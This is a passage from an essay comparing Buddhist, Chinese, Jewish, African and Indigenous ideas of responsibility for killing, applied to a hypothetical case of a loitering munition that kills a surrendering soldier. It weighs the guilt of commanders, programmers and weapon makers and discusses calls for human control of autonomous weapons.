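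The commentary discusses a case that bears on the programmer's guilt, in which a man digs a hole for some other purpose and thinks in passing that it could kill someone. The teachers disagreed about whether he was guilty, and the commentary decided that he is not guilty unless he dug the hole in order to kill. That ruling would clear an engineer who wrote recognition software for crop surveys and later found it in a weapon, but it gives much weaker grounds for clearing one who wrote a target profile for a warhead.

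### An army with one purpose

Vasubandhu, an Indian philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, takes a far wider view of who shares in a killing. His *Abhidharmakosha*, a treatise on Buddhist doctrine, holds that when people join together for a common purpose, as in an army or a hunting party, and one of them kills, all are as guilty as he is. By assembling to kill, they incite each other even without speaking. Even a man the king forces to join is guilty, unless he has resolved not to kill anyone even to save his own life.

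Vasubandhu holds each participant guilty of the whole killing, unlike the jurists who split the diya among a mangonel's crew. The commander, the officers who approved his plan and the technician who charged the munition's battery would all be fully guilty. This closes the accountability gap but gives a court very little help, because it does not distinguish the commander from the technician. It also fits some contributors badly, such as the programmer, who never assembled with anyone.

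Vasubandhu also had to explain how someone can be responsible for a killing that happens while he is busy with something else. Some Buddhists thought that giving an order creates an invisible kind of action that stays with the person who gave it. The Sautrantikas, a rival school, thought that when the agent carries out the order, the stream of mental events that makes up the instigator changes in a way that will later produce karmic results. Yashomitra, a later commentator translated in Study Buddhism's *Analysis of Ordering Someone to Commit a Harmful Action in Sautrantika*, applies the same account to harm that a person does by his own means. On either theory, the 26 minutes between the release and the death do not affect responsibility for the killing.

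Vasubandhu held that a killer who dies before his victim does not incur the completed act of killing, because the life that made the effort has ended and his next life has done nothing. If a shell had killed the commander at 14:10, the munition would still have killed the soldier at 14:26, but the commander would not have carried the full guilt. This rule matters more for a weapon that can stay in the air for hours, or a mine that can stay in the ground for decades, than for an archer's arrow.

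### Whether a Buddhist may be a soldier

If Vasubandhu is right, it is hard to see how a Buddhist can join an army. The ICRC's *Buddhist Guidance Support for Contemporary Armed Forces* (2026), a leaflet for soldiers, takes a milder view, noting that the Buddha did not tell rulers to disband their armies or encourage soldiers to leave them. He condemned the trade in weapons as a livelihood, but not soldiering, so on this reading the munition's maker has a worse occupation than the commander who used it.

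Swearer, in *Buddhism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, likewise finds that the monastic rules take armies for granted. A monk needs a good reason to visit an army on active duty, may stay only two or three nights, and must not watch a battle. But because these rules are for monks, their not condemning soldiers is weak evidence that the Buddha approved of soldiers.

Other texts are harsher. In one discourse, a warrior asks the Buddha whether men who die fighting go to heaven. The Buddha twice declines to answer but, when pressed, says that a man who dies in battle wishing for his enemies' deaths goes to hell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* notes that Buddhists explicitly rejected the Hindu promise of heaven for a soldier in a just war. The philosopher Candrakirti thought that giving one's life in battle deserved no more respect than giving one's fortune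 to gambling and drink.

In *The Buddhist Ethics of Killing*, Kovacic (2020) considers it indisputable that Buddhist ethics prohibits intentional killing. He allows for a few exceptions in Mahayana texts, but these concern people of extraordinary wisdom, not ordinary soldiers. He also lists modern scholars who defend killing in some cases, including defensive war. Buddhist kings fought wars, and monks praised some of them for it. In the Mahavamsa, a Sri Lankan chronicle of about the sixth century, King Dutugemunu feels remorse after defeating a Tamil king. According to Swearer, the chronicle justifies him on the grounds that he defended Buddhism, lacked personal ambition and respected his dead enemy. A group of monks also consoles him by claiming that only one and a half of the people he killed counted as human, because the rest were not Buddhists. The five conditions do not support the monks'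 claim, because a Tamil soldier is a living being.

Buddhism may tolerate soldiering as an occupation and still hold that each killing has consequences for the soldier. Andrew Bartles-Smith, who led the Red Cross's project on Buddhism, writes on an ICRC blog that Buddhism expects less of laypeople, who have worldly responsibilities, than of monks. The project's book, *Buddhism and International Humanitarian Law* (Bartles-Smith, Crosby, Harvey and colleagues, 2024), includes a chapter called "The Paradox of the Buddhist Soldier".

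This produces an argument for autonomous weapons that no Muslim or Hindu source in this debate has made. If killing damages the killer, an army could protect its soldiers by having fewer of them kill. A company of riflemen who stop the advance might kill in fear and hatred, which monks warn soldiers against, while the commander who releases a munition does it once, perhaps quite calmly. But under Vasubandhu's rule, the riflemen still share the commander's guilt if they belong to the same army. The commander's calm also doesn't ensure restraint. A rifleman who hates his enemy may still be moved to spare him when he raises his rifle over his head, but at 14:26 nobody was in a position to make that choice.

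### Killing from compassion

The best-known Buddhist defence of killing comes from the Mahayana, the branch of Buddhism whose followers aim to become Buddhas for the benefit of all beings. A person on that path is a *bodhisattva*. In the Skill in Means Sutra, the Buddha recalls an earlier life as the captain of a ship carrying five hundred merchants. He learns that a robber among the passengers plans to murder them all. If he warns the merchants, they will kill the robber in anger and suffer for it in hell. If he does nothing, the robber will carry out the murders and suffer far longer. So the captain kills the robber himself, ready to go to hell in his place.

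The philosopher Asanga generalized this. In his example, a bodhisattva sees a thief about to murder many people of the highest moral standing for a pittance (Jenkins, 2011, *On the auspiciousness of compassionate violence*). Asanga permits the bodhisattva to kill the thief if he acts with horror at the deed and compassion for the thief, and accepts that he may go to hell for it. The bodhisattva then commits no fault and even gains merit.

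A machine cannot meet the conditions that excused the captain, because it has no compassion for the thief and cannot risk hell for his sake. The sacrifice is an important part of the defence because it separates the captain from someone who merely finds killing convenient. A machine could correctly calculate that one death would prevent five hundred and still not meet these conditions.

The commander could have the compassion, while the machine only carries out the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes officials who send an army to stop a genocide out of compassion for everyone involved, including the killers, and suggests that Mahayana Buddhists might accept this. Those officials do not know the people their soldiers will kill. If compassion for a whole class of people is enough in their case, it seems that it should also be enough for someone who releases a munition.

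That argument might justify the release, but not this death. The captain kills the robber to save him from the crime he is about to commit. A surrendering soldier is not about to commit a crime, so killing him saves neither him nor anyone else. Asanga's bodhisattva must know what the thief intends at that moment, and the target profile contained nothing about intentions. Mahayana texts that allow defensive war also require care. According to the sutra known as the *Range of the Bodhisattva*, a ruler may escape retribution for deaths in war if he acted "with heedfulness and compassion", and leaving nobody to watch for a surrender shows little heedfulness.

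Theravada Buddhists, who predominate in Sri Lanka and most of mainland Southeast Asia, mostly reject good motives as a defence. In the Vinaya, some monks praise death to a sick companion out of compassion, he dies, and the Buddha rules that they have committed the full offence. Another monk asks an executioner to kill a condemned man with a single blow instead of torturing him. The executioner agrees, and the monk loses his place in the community. The reason given in Theravada scholastic texts is that the thought that carries out a killing always contains aversion, even if the killer feels compassion just before it, or smiles. By this reasoning, a better motive for building the munition, such as sparing civilians, would not make its user's act harmless.

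### The machines that guarded the Buddha's relics

Buddhist storytellers imagined machines that kill by themselves. The *Lokapannatti*, a Pali text from medieval Burma, tells of a western land called Roma-visaya, whose engineers built mechanical beings for trade, farming and catching criminals. They kept the craft secret by sending machines to kill any engineer who left. A man from Pataliputta in India learned the craft there and hid the plans in a cut in his thigh. The machines killed him, but his son brought the body home, recovered the plans and built mechanical guardians for King Ajatasattu.

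In The Conversation's *Robots guarded Buddha's relics in a legend of ancient India*, the historian Adrienne Mayor describes a king who buried the Buddha's relics in an underground chamber guarded by machines that whirled like the wind and slashed at intruders with swords. According to a prophecy, they would guard the relics until a future king came to distribute them. That king was Ashoka, who ruled in the third century BCE, but the machines blocked him as they would have blocked a thief. In one version, a god disables them with an arrow to a joint. In another, the engineer's son shows Ashoka how to control them.

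The guardians are fixed devices, much like the pit for whoever may fall in, and they targeted anyone who entered. They failed with the rightful king, the one visitor everyone expected, because their builders knew he would come but gave them no way to recognize him. Similarly, the munition's maker knew that soldiers surrender but tested only one gesture of surrender.

The legend counts against the idea that Buddhists have always found such machines repugnant, since in it they protect the religion's holiest objects. It offers little evidence about whether they are permissible, because the storytellers do not discuss who bears the kamma for a dead intruder, and Ajatasattu, who murdered his father to gain the throne, is a poor moral guide.

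### Modern writers on machines and intention

Buddhist writing on AI has grown quickly, but little of it concerns weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's section on AI deals with attention and privacy. *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (Acep and Kwang 2025), an Indonesian review, discusses cetana and moral responsibility in general, as do Cheab and Chhem (2025) in a Cambodian collection of essays.

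Karunathilaka (2026) mentions autonomous weapons in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Buddhist Thought*, a conference paper from Sri Lanka. Karunathilaka argues that AI cannot do right or wrong, because intention requires consciousness and AI consists only of physical processes. On this view, the kamma for any harm stays with the people who designed, authorized and deployed the system, according to their greed, ill will or delusion. Karunathilaka also holds that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions conflicts with the precept against killing, and that this conflict supports calls for human oversight.

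Karunathilaka's argument shows that the machine is not guilty but does not establish that a human is, because the five conditions require someone to have had knowledge and intent, and a designer may have had neither. The rule on pits connects the commander to the death, but Karunathilaka does not use it. The appeal to the precept is also too broad, since a rifle conflicts with the precept as well, and a killing under human oversight is still harmful. A Buddhist who wants to object specifically to autonomous weapons needs a further premise, for example that a person who looks at his enemy may relent.

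Soka Gakkai's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a statement by a large Japanese lay Buddhist movement, instead bases its call for human control on respect for the dignity of life. This argument is easier for diplomats to use but relies less on distinctively Buddhist ideas.

Karunathilaka's premise that a machine cannot be conscious is also less secure in Buddhism than it would be in a religion that teaches that people have souls. Buddhists deny that human beings have a permanent self, and describe a person as a stream of physical and mental events. The Dalai Lama told a group of scientists in the 1980s that he could not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer. If one ever did, the machine would have intentions and kamma of its own. It would then be an agent under orders instead of a device like a pit, and a commander whose munition killed the wrong person would have a much better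 defence.

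## Chinese thought on commanders, restraint and defensive machines

Most classical Chinese writing on war comes from the Warring States era (481–221 BCE), when seven large states and many small ones fought until one of them, Qin, conquered the rest. The Chinese writers mostly asked whether a ruler had the authority to fight and whether the war benefited anyone, while Buddhists looked for the intention behind a death. The Chinese writers also argued about whether an army should fight fairly, and their favourite example was a battle from an earlier century.

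### The duke who waited for his enemy

In 638 BCE Duke Xiang of Song met an army from the state of Chu at the river Hong. His men had formed ranks while the enemy was still crossing. According to the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle that the Chinese Text Project publishes online, his minister of war urged him to attack at once because Chu had more men. The duke refused, and he refused again when the minister repeated the request after the Chu troops had crossed but before they had formed ranks. Chu then formed up and routed his army. His guards died, he was wounded in the thigh, and his people blamed him.

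The duke replied that a gentleman does not wound a man twice or capture a man with grey hair, and that he would not sound the drum against an army that had not drawn up its ranks. His half-brother Ziyu told the duke he did not understand war. Ziyu said that an enemy stuck in a narrow place was a gift from Heaven, and that anyone who could not bear to wound a man twice had better not wound him at all.

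Later writers disagreed about the duke's conduct. The Gongyang commentary, an early work on the official annals of the period, praised him for remembering ritual in a crisis and held that even King Wen, a model of virtue, could not have fought better. The Guliang commentary, a rival work, criticized him for taking untrained people to war, which it equated with throwing an army away (Chinese Text Project, *Duke Xi Year 23*). Han Feizi, a theorist of state power, told the story as a warning against admiring benevolence, and in 1938 Mao Zedong called the duke's ethics asinine. The duke had not always been humane himself. Three years before the battle, he had ordered an ally to sacrifice the ruler of a small state at an altar, hoping to win over the eastern tribes.

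He had not invented his rule, though. The *Sima Fa*, a military manual from about the fourth century BCE, also credits the ancients with waiting until the enemy had lined up. Fair fighting was therefore as contested in China as in India.

The quarrel has limited bearing on the test case because Ziyu was defending attacks on an army that had come to fight. He did not discuss men who surrender, and he spoke of capturing the old men, not killing them. The duke also lost the battle because of his restraint, whereas circling once more would have delayed the commander's munition by perhaps a minute.

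### Who may punish whom

Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, and Xunzi, in the third, were the leading Confucians of the era after Confucius. Both accepted offensive war only to punish a bad ruler. Fraser explains in *The Mozi and Just War Theory in Pre-Han Thought* that this makes authority the central problem, since a man may not beat his neighbour's son merely because the boy deserves it. Mencius held that states of equal rank could not punish each other and that only an "official of Heaven" could punish a ruler.

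When King Xuan of Qi invaded Yan, whose ruler had been cruel, Mencius supported the aim but condemned the king for killing and imprisoning the people of Yan and destroying their temples. Xunzi gave more detailed rules of conduct, writing that a true king's army does not kill the old or the weak, destroy crops, move covertly, or seize people who submit.

Both men expected such wars to be nearly bloodless, because the people of a misgoverned state would welcome a humane army as they would welcome rain. Fraser is rightly suspicious of this. Nobody could measure how welcome an army was, and Qin used a later version of the doctrine, "righteous arms", to celebrate its own conquests.

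A Confucian would therefore ask what sort of ruler the commander serves, which the test case leaves out. If he serves a tyrant who started the war, no choice of weapon makes his part in it right. If he serves a humane ruler defending the country, Xunzi's rules apply, and the dead soldier was submitting. The comparison with punishment raises another objection, because a judge has to know whom he is sentencing, and the munition selected the soldier by his outline. But Xunzi also let the army fight those who resisted without trying each of them first, so this objection applies only from the moment the soldier gave up.

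### The ox that the king saw

Mencius also told a story about unseen victims (1A7). King Xuan noticed a man leading an ox to sacrifice, could not bear its frightened look, and ordered him to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being stingy. Mencius, more kindly, said the king had done it because he had seen the ox but not the sheep.

The soldier at 14:26 was in the same position as the sheep because the commander could not see him. A Buddhist critic of autonomous weapons needs the premise that a person who looks at his enemy may relent, and the story supports it.

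A defender of the munition could also use the story to argue that distance protects the commander's humanity. Mencius did not tell the king to look at the sheep he had substituted for the ox. He called the exchange a humane device and added that a gentleman keeps away from the kitchen. He then asked, however, why the king's kindness reached animals but not his own people, and urged him to extend it to them. On that reading, not seeing the victim explains a lack of pity but does not excuse it, and the commander has to make up for it by other means, such as leaving somebody to watch. A consistent Confucian would have to ask something similar of artillery crews, who cannot see their victims either.

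Mencius argued that a ruler who lets people starve and blames the harvest is like someone who stabs a man and blames the weapon (1A3). This argument suits the test case because the ruler, like the commander, never meant to kill those particular people. The ruler had failed to take precautions that were in his power.

Weapon makers are also open to blame. Mencius remarked that an arrow-maker worries only that his arrows may fail to hurt people, while an armour-maker worries that people may get hurt, so one should choose a trade carefully (2A7). The munition's maker seems to have shared the arrow-maker's concern, since it tested only one gesture that would make the weapon hold its fire.

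### The engineers who defended other people's cities

The Mohists, followers of Mozi in the fifth century BCE and after, taught equal concern for everyone, near or far, and judged a policy by its benefits and harms to all. They opposed wars of aggression on those grounds. In one argument, they asked why people who condemn increasingly serious crimes, from stealing peaches to stealing livestock to murdering someone for a coat and a sword, praise the invasion of a state. If someone pointed to the few states that had grown rich by conquest, the Mohists compared aggression to a medicine that helps four or five patients in ten thousand.

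The Mohists allowed punitive war in theory, but only if Heaven authorized it with public miracles, such as a giant bird with a human head. That left defensive war, in which they were experts. Philosophy Now's *Mohist Anti Militarism and Just War Theory* notes that they offered their military skills only to smaller states under threat.

In the best-known story about Mozi and his followers, the engineer Gongshu Ban builds siege engines for the state of Chu to use against the small state of Song. Mozi walks for ten days and nights to reach the king of Chu and compares him to a man with a fine carriage who steals his neighbour's broken cart. The king admits the point but says that the engines are ready. Mozi then lays out his belt as a city wall and defeats all nine of Gongshu's methods of attack in a model siege. Meanwhile, three hundred of Mozi's followers are preparing to defend Song. The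 king calls off the invasion.

Gongshu also appears in the *Mozi* as the maker of a wooden bird that flew for three days without landing. Mozi criticised the bird for not benefiting people, rather than for flying by itself. He said that a carpenter's linchpin, cut in a moment and able to carry a heavy load, was the better piece of work, because only what benefits people counts as skilful.

### Would the Mohists allow autonomous defences?

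A machine that shoots down incoming missiles would pass the Mohist test easily, since it protects a city and kills nobody. A gun that guards a wall and fires automatically at attackers would probably pass too, if the city belonged to a state that had done no wrong. Mohist siege manuals contain many devices for killing besiegers. They also describe a sensor for detecting enemy tunnellers, a jar sunk in the ground with hide stretched over its mouth. A man with sharp hearing listened at the jar, but this is no evidence that the Mohists insisted on human control, because they had no way to automate the listening.

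However, the contrast between defence and aggression applies to wars, and a machine may serve in either kind. The *Annals of Lü Buwei*, a compendium that scholars at the Qin court completed by 239 BCE, rejects the contrast itself. It argues that attack and defence are a single activity, and that anyone who defends every victim of an attack will end up killing innocent soldiers to protect a tyrant. Fraser replies on the Mohists' behalf that attack and defence have different ends, even where their tactics overlap, and that the Mohists never promised to defend the guilty.

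His answer rescues the Mohist theory of war but makes "defensive weapon" a doubtful category. The loitering munition is defensive while it circles over farmland that an aggressor is crossing, but offensive if the defending army later takes it over the border, which it could not do with a city wall. A government that wanted to justify its autonomous defences on Mohist grounds would do best with machines that cannot travel, and would still have to show that it had not started the war. Muhammad and Rahmani, who allow autonomous weapons for defence under Islamic law, need a similar limit.

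A just cause also does not settle how an autonomous weapon may treat the people it fires at. The Mohists are less help on this question than the Confucians, whom they mocked for showing mercy to retreating soldiers. The historian David Graff takes the passage mocking the Confucians to mean that the Mohists rejected rules of conduct in war. Fraser reads it more narrowly, as a refusal to spare vicious soldiers in a punitive war, which leaves room for mercy to worthier opponents. Fraser's reading seems better, but it still does not give soldiers of every army a right to live if they surrender.

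A Mohist would have to judge the death by its results. Killing a man who had stopped fighting did nothing for the defence, so his death was simply a loss. But if the munition halted the advance and killed one man, where a company of riflemen would have killed a dozen, a Mohist might well approve of its release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Mohists as looking for objective standards that would guide judgement reliably and impartially. People of that temper might prefer a well-tested machine to a frightened soldier, though they would be harder to persuade about this munition.

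### Ill-omened tools

Chapter 31 of the *Laozi*, the founding Daoist text, calls weapons tools of ill omen. A gentleman uses them only when he has no choice, and then calmly. Anyone who finds victory beautiful enjoys killing people, so the victors should weep for the dead and mark the occasion with funeral rites. The philosopher Ellen Zhang, cited by Frettingham and Hwang, explains that Daoists do not speak of "righteous war" because the phrase implies that such a war is good.

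The chapter permits releasing the weapon if the commander had no other way to stop thirty men. If he had a rifle company or could have pulled back, it probably does not. It contains no rule about surrender, but a Daoist could condemn the killing simply because it was avoidable. The chapter also calls for grief afterwards, which an autonomous weapon makes easy to skip because no one on the commander's side pulled a trigger or saw the man die. Yet generals of Laozi's time did not see most of the dead either, and the funeral rites may have been meant for them.

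Another Daoist classic, the *Zhuangzi*, contains a broader attack on machines. An old gardener waters his plots from a jar and refuses to use a well-sweep, a simple lever for raising water. He says that people who use machines come to have a machine's heart. His word for machine, *ji*, also meant the trigger of a crossbow. His objection applies to machines in general, so it would rule out pumps as well as munitions.

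### The general's judgement

Sunzi's *Art of War* is the most famous of the military classics, a set of manuals that the Song dynasty made standard reading for officers in the eleventh century. It says a general should be wise, trustworthy, humane, brave and strict. He should adapt to the enemy as water adapts to the ground, and he may disobey his ruler when conditions in the field require it.

The munition could do none of this. It followed a target description fixed before launch, and an enemy who learned the description could fool it with scarecrows carrying poles. The commander could do little better, because for 26 minutes he received no information about the men he was fighting. Sunzi wrote that knowledge of the enemy must come from people, not from spirits, analogy with past events or calculation. He was recommending spies, so this can hardly be read as a ban on sensors. But he would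 surely have thought it reckless to fight in open country without current information about the enemy.

Sunzi's objection would mostly be that killing a soldier who is trying to surrender makes the war harder to win. He advised generals to treat prisoners well and leave a surrounded enemy a way out, because desperate men fight harder. Like Kautilya, he would have regretted the soldier's death as a waste. If the munition had recognized every sign of surrender and the enemy had no way to fool it, very little in the *Art of War* would count against using it.

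The *Sima Fa* provides a stronger basis for objection. It tells an army on a punitive expedition to leave the old and young unharmed, to treat wounded enemies and send them home, and not to regard even grown men as hostile unless they resist. The munition's profile reversed that presumption by treating everyone with a long weapon as hostile until he made the right gesture. The commander could reply that the rule protects the inhabitants of an invaded country, and that these were soldiers advancing on him. That is a fair reply for the infantry as a whole, but it does not cover the one man who had stopped resisting.

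### Confucian writing on military AI

Very few scholars have applied these ideas to autonomous weapons, and Mohist and Daoist studies of the subject are even harder to find. The chapter *Confucian Robotic Ethics* cites military drones that can strike or hold fire when they detect civilians, but only as an example of machine decisions that already have moral consequences. The chapter is about robot morality in general and what it reveals about the flaws of Kantian and utilitarian ethics. In *The Polymathics of AI Ethics*, Venegas Obando (2025) compares how Kant, Mencius and the *Laozi* would explain the return of a lost wallet, and proposes building AI that can draw on all three. Venegas Obando mentions retaliation in a conflict once, as one of several decisions that AI may influence.

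Chinese scholars who write about military AI do not always start from the classics. In a Chinese article on the ethics and governance of offensive AI, Wang Yingming and Shi Chao (2025) warn that opaque software makes it unclear who is responsible and that machine judgement cannot be controlled in complex settings. They call for human "moral sovereignty" over machines. Mencius would have agreed, but they work in a school of Marxism and their abstract does not appeal to any ancient school. The classics are also a poor guide to how China's government defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon, or how it votes.

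The most promising Confucian argument about autonomous weapons may come from an essay that is not about machines. Hejdahl's *Why the Military Needs Confucian Virtues*, written for a US Naval Academy ethics course, begins with recruits who have to shine their shoes, and with how easily repeated actions become habits. Confucians thought that people acquire humaneness in much the same way. An officer who has held his fire when enemy soldiers raised their hands has practised mercy. If machines face the enemy for him throughout his career, he may have little mercy left when he next has to make the decision himself. The argument depends on a testable claim about military training, and it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

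## Jewish, African and Indigenous law on killing through others

The rabbis of the Talmud, a collection of Jewish legal debate completed around the sixth century, argued at length about whose act a killing is when one person arranges it and another carries it out. Chinese writers on war said little about this question. Jewish law also helped shape European ideas of war, but it belongs in this comparison because its rules developed outside the Christian just war tradition and deal directly with agency.

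### No agent for wrongdoing

In Jewish law, a person's agent usually counts as the person himself. A man can marry or divorce through an agent, and one member of a group can slaughter the Passover lamb for all of them. Wrongdoing is an exception. If one man tells another to steal an ox, the thief is liable and cannot blame his instructions. The reason, given in the Talmudic passage translated in Sefaria's *The Algorithm Ate My Homework*, is that someone who hears conflicting instructions from a master and a student should obey the master. Here the master is God, and the student is whoever gave the order.

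This rule would help the commander in the test case if the munition were an agent who could have obeyed God instead. Two rabbis, Ravina and Rav Sama, spelled out that condition while discussing a courtyard. A courtyard can acquire ownerless property for its owner, so who is liable if it "acquires" something that belongs to somebody else? Ravina held that a sender escapes liability only if his agent is also bound by the law, and Rav Sama held that the agent must have been able to refuse. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable.

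Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, applies both conditions to machines. He concludes that liability stays with a person, because a machine is not bound by the commandments and cannot refuse its orders. His paper is a responsum, a rabbi's formal answer to a legal question, and the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved it 18 to 0.

Under the Mishnah, the law code on which the Talmud comments, a person who sends a child or a mentally incompetent adult out with fire is liable only "under the law of heaven" (Posen Library, *Mishnah Bava Kamma*). Nobody is then liable in a human court, as the Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 5* points out. Using an agent without legal capacity can therefore leave the same gap in liability that critics of autonomous weapons object to.

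Two third-century rabbis disagreed about how wide this gap is. Resh Lakish exempted only a sender who hands over a glowing coal, which the child still has to fan into a flame. Rabbi Yohanan also exempted a sender who hands over a flame, but not one who supplies the kindling, the wood and the light together. The commander supplied the warhead, the target profile and the search area, so he would probably be liable under either view. His lawyer could answer that he left the selection of the victim to the munition, and that this is a larger step than fanning a coal.

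### Fires, floods and dogs

Yohanan and Resh Lakish also disagreed about why a person must pay when his fire spreads. Yohanan compared the fire to arrows the person has shot, which makes the damage that person's own act. Resh Lakish treated the fire as the person's property, like an ox that gets loose. A munition that dives at a man seems closer to the arrow than to the ox.

Nevins explains that wind excuses the person who lit a fire only if it was an unusually strong gust that nobody could have expected. A commander has reason to expect a surrender, so a surrender is more like an ordinary wind.

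The rules on murder are narrower than the rules on damage. A man who ties up his enemy and releases water that kills him at once is a murderer. If the water reaches the victim only after flowing further, the rabbis call it a "second force" and do not count the death as murder. Someone who sets a dog on another person does wrong, but the dog is considered to bite of its own accord.

Nevins reports that two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, used such cases to argue that a passenger in a self-driving car is not liable for an accident he could not have anticipated. They also cited Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century scholar, who contrasted a yoked ox, which is a tool in the ploughman's hands, with a pack donkey, which walks by itself and only half attends to its driver. The munition resembles the donkey because it searched on its own for 26 minutes.

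These precedents would probably spare the commander a murder conviction, but they do not clear him. Maimonides's twelfth-century code, translated in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Murderer and the Preservation of Life*, holds that a man who hires a killer, or leaves someone tied up in front of a lion, has shed blood and deserves death at the hands of God, although no court may execute him. Maimonides adds that a king may execute such people, and that otherwise the court should flog and imprison them. The commander is less guilty than they are, because he did not want a surrendering man dead. But the code shows that a state can still punish someone for killing indirectly after acquitting him of murder.

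### Three rabbinic answers on autonomous weapons

Nevins concludes that autonomous weapons must not use lethal force against people without human direction, though he treats systems that attack missiles, mines or sensors differently. One reason for this limit is that commanders might otherwise release weapons without expecting to answer for the results. Nevins finds that liability stays with a person, but under the law on indirect harm, a court may find little to convict that person of. He quotes Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, who feared that a learned thief could use the rules on indirect harm to plan a perfect robbery, and who called on leading rabbis to close the loophole.

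Another of his reasons is weaker. He says Jewish law demands exceptionally strong evidence before anyone may kill a human being. But that standard, which requires two witnesses, applies to courts, not to soldiers deciding whether to fire.

Rabbi Michael Abraham starts from much the same premise as Nevins but reaches the opposite conclusion. He supports autonomous weapons in principle because the programmer and the commanders are human beings who bear moral responsibility. His argument would be a good one if the only problem were finding somebody to blame.

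Berman (2020), in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that an agent must also be able to refuse. In the First Book of Samuel, King Saul orders his guards to kill the priests of Nob. They refuse, so he has to turn to an outsider, Doeg the Edomite, who kills 85 priests. In the Second Book, King David has Uriah placed where the fighting is fiercest so that the enemy will kill him. The prophet Nathan tells David that he himself killed Uriah with the sword of the Ammonites. The Talmud records a minority opinion that this verse makes a sender liable even for what a competent agent does.

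Saul's and David's orders were wicked from the start, but the commander's order at 14:00 was at least arguably lawful. The time to refuse was 14:26, when a rifleman could have declined to shoot. Berman doubts that anyone could program a machine to refuse in this way, and thinks Jewish law could hardly approve autonomous weapons until someone does.

He also argues that because Jewish law requires a human to slaughter animals, it must be at least as strict about killing people. The rabbis did, however, allow a knife fixed to a water wheel if the first rush of water a person released drove the cut, but not if a later flow did. They used the same test for murder by flooding, and a munition that has been circling for 26 minutes fails it. But the slaughter rule, like the more lenient Islamic rules on hunting dogs, concerns food and is weak evidence about soldiers.

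Berman is more lenient about static defensive weapons, which for him include land mines, and thinks self-defence may even require them. But his argument about refusal should count against mines as well, because a mine cannot refuse either. It also cannot tell a surrendering soldier from an attacking one.

Sapir's popular essay *Jewish Ethics in an Age of Autonomous Warfare* calls broad use of autonomous weapons "a terrible moral mistake". Rabbinic rulings on the subject remain rare.

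### Whether the soldier had a right to live

Tablet's *What Judaism Says About Drones* finds no Jewish rule against unequal combat, such as sending an aircraft against men on foot, unlike the Hindu rules that match chariot with chariot. The Talmud tells a person to strike first at someone who is coming to kill him. But Maimonides holds a defender guilty of bloodshed if he kills a pursuer he could have stopped by wounding him, and by 14:26 the soldier was no longer pursuing anyone.

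The biblical law of war is harsher. Deuteronomy 20 requires the army to spare a city that accepts terms, but to kill the men of a city that refuses and then falls. It does not mention an individual who surrenders during a battle. The story of the prophet Elisha is a better precedent, because he forbids the king of Israel to kill captured enemies and has him feed them instead. Berman adds that many rabbis give weight to international law, partly through the principle that the law of the land is binding. A modern rabbi, relying on treaties as much as on Deuteronomy, would therefore probably hold that the commander's side had a duty to spare the soldier.

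### Rules among the Nuer, the Somali and the Zulu

Anthropologists have described some African peoples' rules of war in detail. E. E. Evans-Pritchard's *The Nuer* (1940) is about a cattle-herding people in what is now South Sudan. Men from the same village fought one another with clubs, because a spear might kill somebody and start a feud, but men from different villages used spears. In wars between Nuer tribes, fighters left women and children alone, did not destroy huts and took no captives. They followed none of these restraints when they raided the neighbouring Dinka.

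A Nuer who killed another Nuer could not eat or drink until a ritual specialist, the leopard-skin chief, had cut his arm to let out the dead man's blood. The chief then negotiated compensation, in principle forty or more cattle. As with the Islamic *diya*, the killer's kin helped to pay it.

Somali custom requires fighters to spare women, children, the old, the sick, guests and peace envoys, among others. The ICRC collected these rules in *Spared from the Spear* (1998). Somali clans also pay compensation jointly, but because most Somalis are Muslims, it is hard to tell how much of this practice is older than Islam.

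Among the Zulu, a man who had killed in battle was polluted until he went through a cleansing ritual. He slit open his victim's body and wore some of the dead man's clothing until the ritual was over. After the Zulu victory over the British at Isandlwana in 1879, many of the men who had killed left the army to be cleansed.

The Nuer later had to decide whether their rules covered killing at a distance. In *Nuer Dilemmas* (1996), the anthropologist Sharon Hutchinson reports that they contrasted the spear, whose force comes from the thrower's arm, with the gun, whose force is inside it. A man with a rifle often did not know whom he had killed. During Sudan's civil war, rebel leaders told Nuer fighters that killing in a "government war" brought neither pollution nor a debt of cattle. The leaders clearly had an interest in saying so, but the episode shows how easily a duty that depends on knowing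 one's victim can lapse when a new weapon makes the victim hard to identify.

If the commander and the dead soldier had both been Nuer, the commander's kin would have owed cattle, though probably fewer for a death he did not intend. If the soldier had been Dinka instead, they would have owed nothing. Zulu practice leaves it unclear whether the commander would be polluted by a death he learned of from a patrol. These rules deal much more with what must follow a killing than with whether the commander could release the munition, so they do not support a verdict on the release.

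### Ubuntu

African writers on autonomous weapons mostly appeal to *ubuntu* instead of the customs of a particular people. The word means humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and writers usually explain it by the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Chengeta brought *ubuntu* into the discussion in 2016 with *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*. Olumba, Oyewole and colleagues use it in *Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* to argue for regulation based on collective human accountability.

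Ubuntu, the idea that people become fully human by recognizing others as human and responding to them, can support an argument against machine killing. On this argument, war damages that relationship but does not end it, because an enemy can still ask for mercy and receive it. A machine cannot recognize anyone as human, so a commander who leaves the killing to it takes away the victim's last chance of a human response. He also makes himself less of a person. Unlike Kahn's dignity objection, which concerns contempt for the victim, this argument includes a harm to the user.

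This argument fits the test case well, because the soldier held up his rifle to appeal to another person and nobody was there to receive the appeal. But like the Confucian argument about unseen victims, it counts against artillery as much as against autonomous weapons. *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective* (2024), a thesis from the University of Pretoria, concludes that AI clearly undermines dignity in some cases and clearly enhances it in others. A defender of autonomous weapons could argue that a machine that reliably spared people who surrender would enhance dignity.

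Under collective accountability, a whole community shares the blame for the soldier's death, but it still has to decide who will compensate his family and whether the commander keeps his post.

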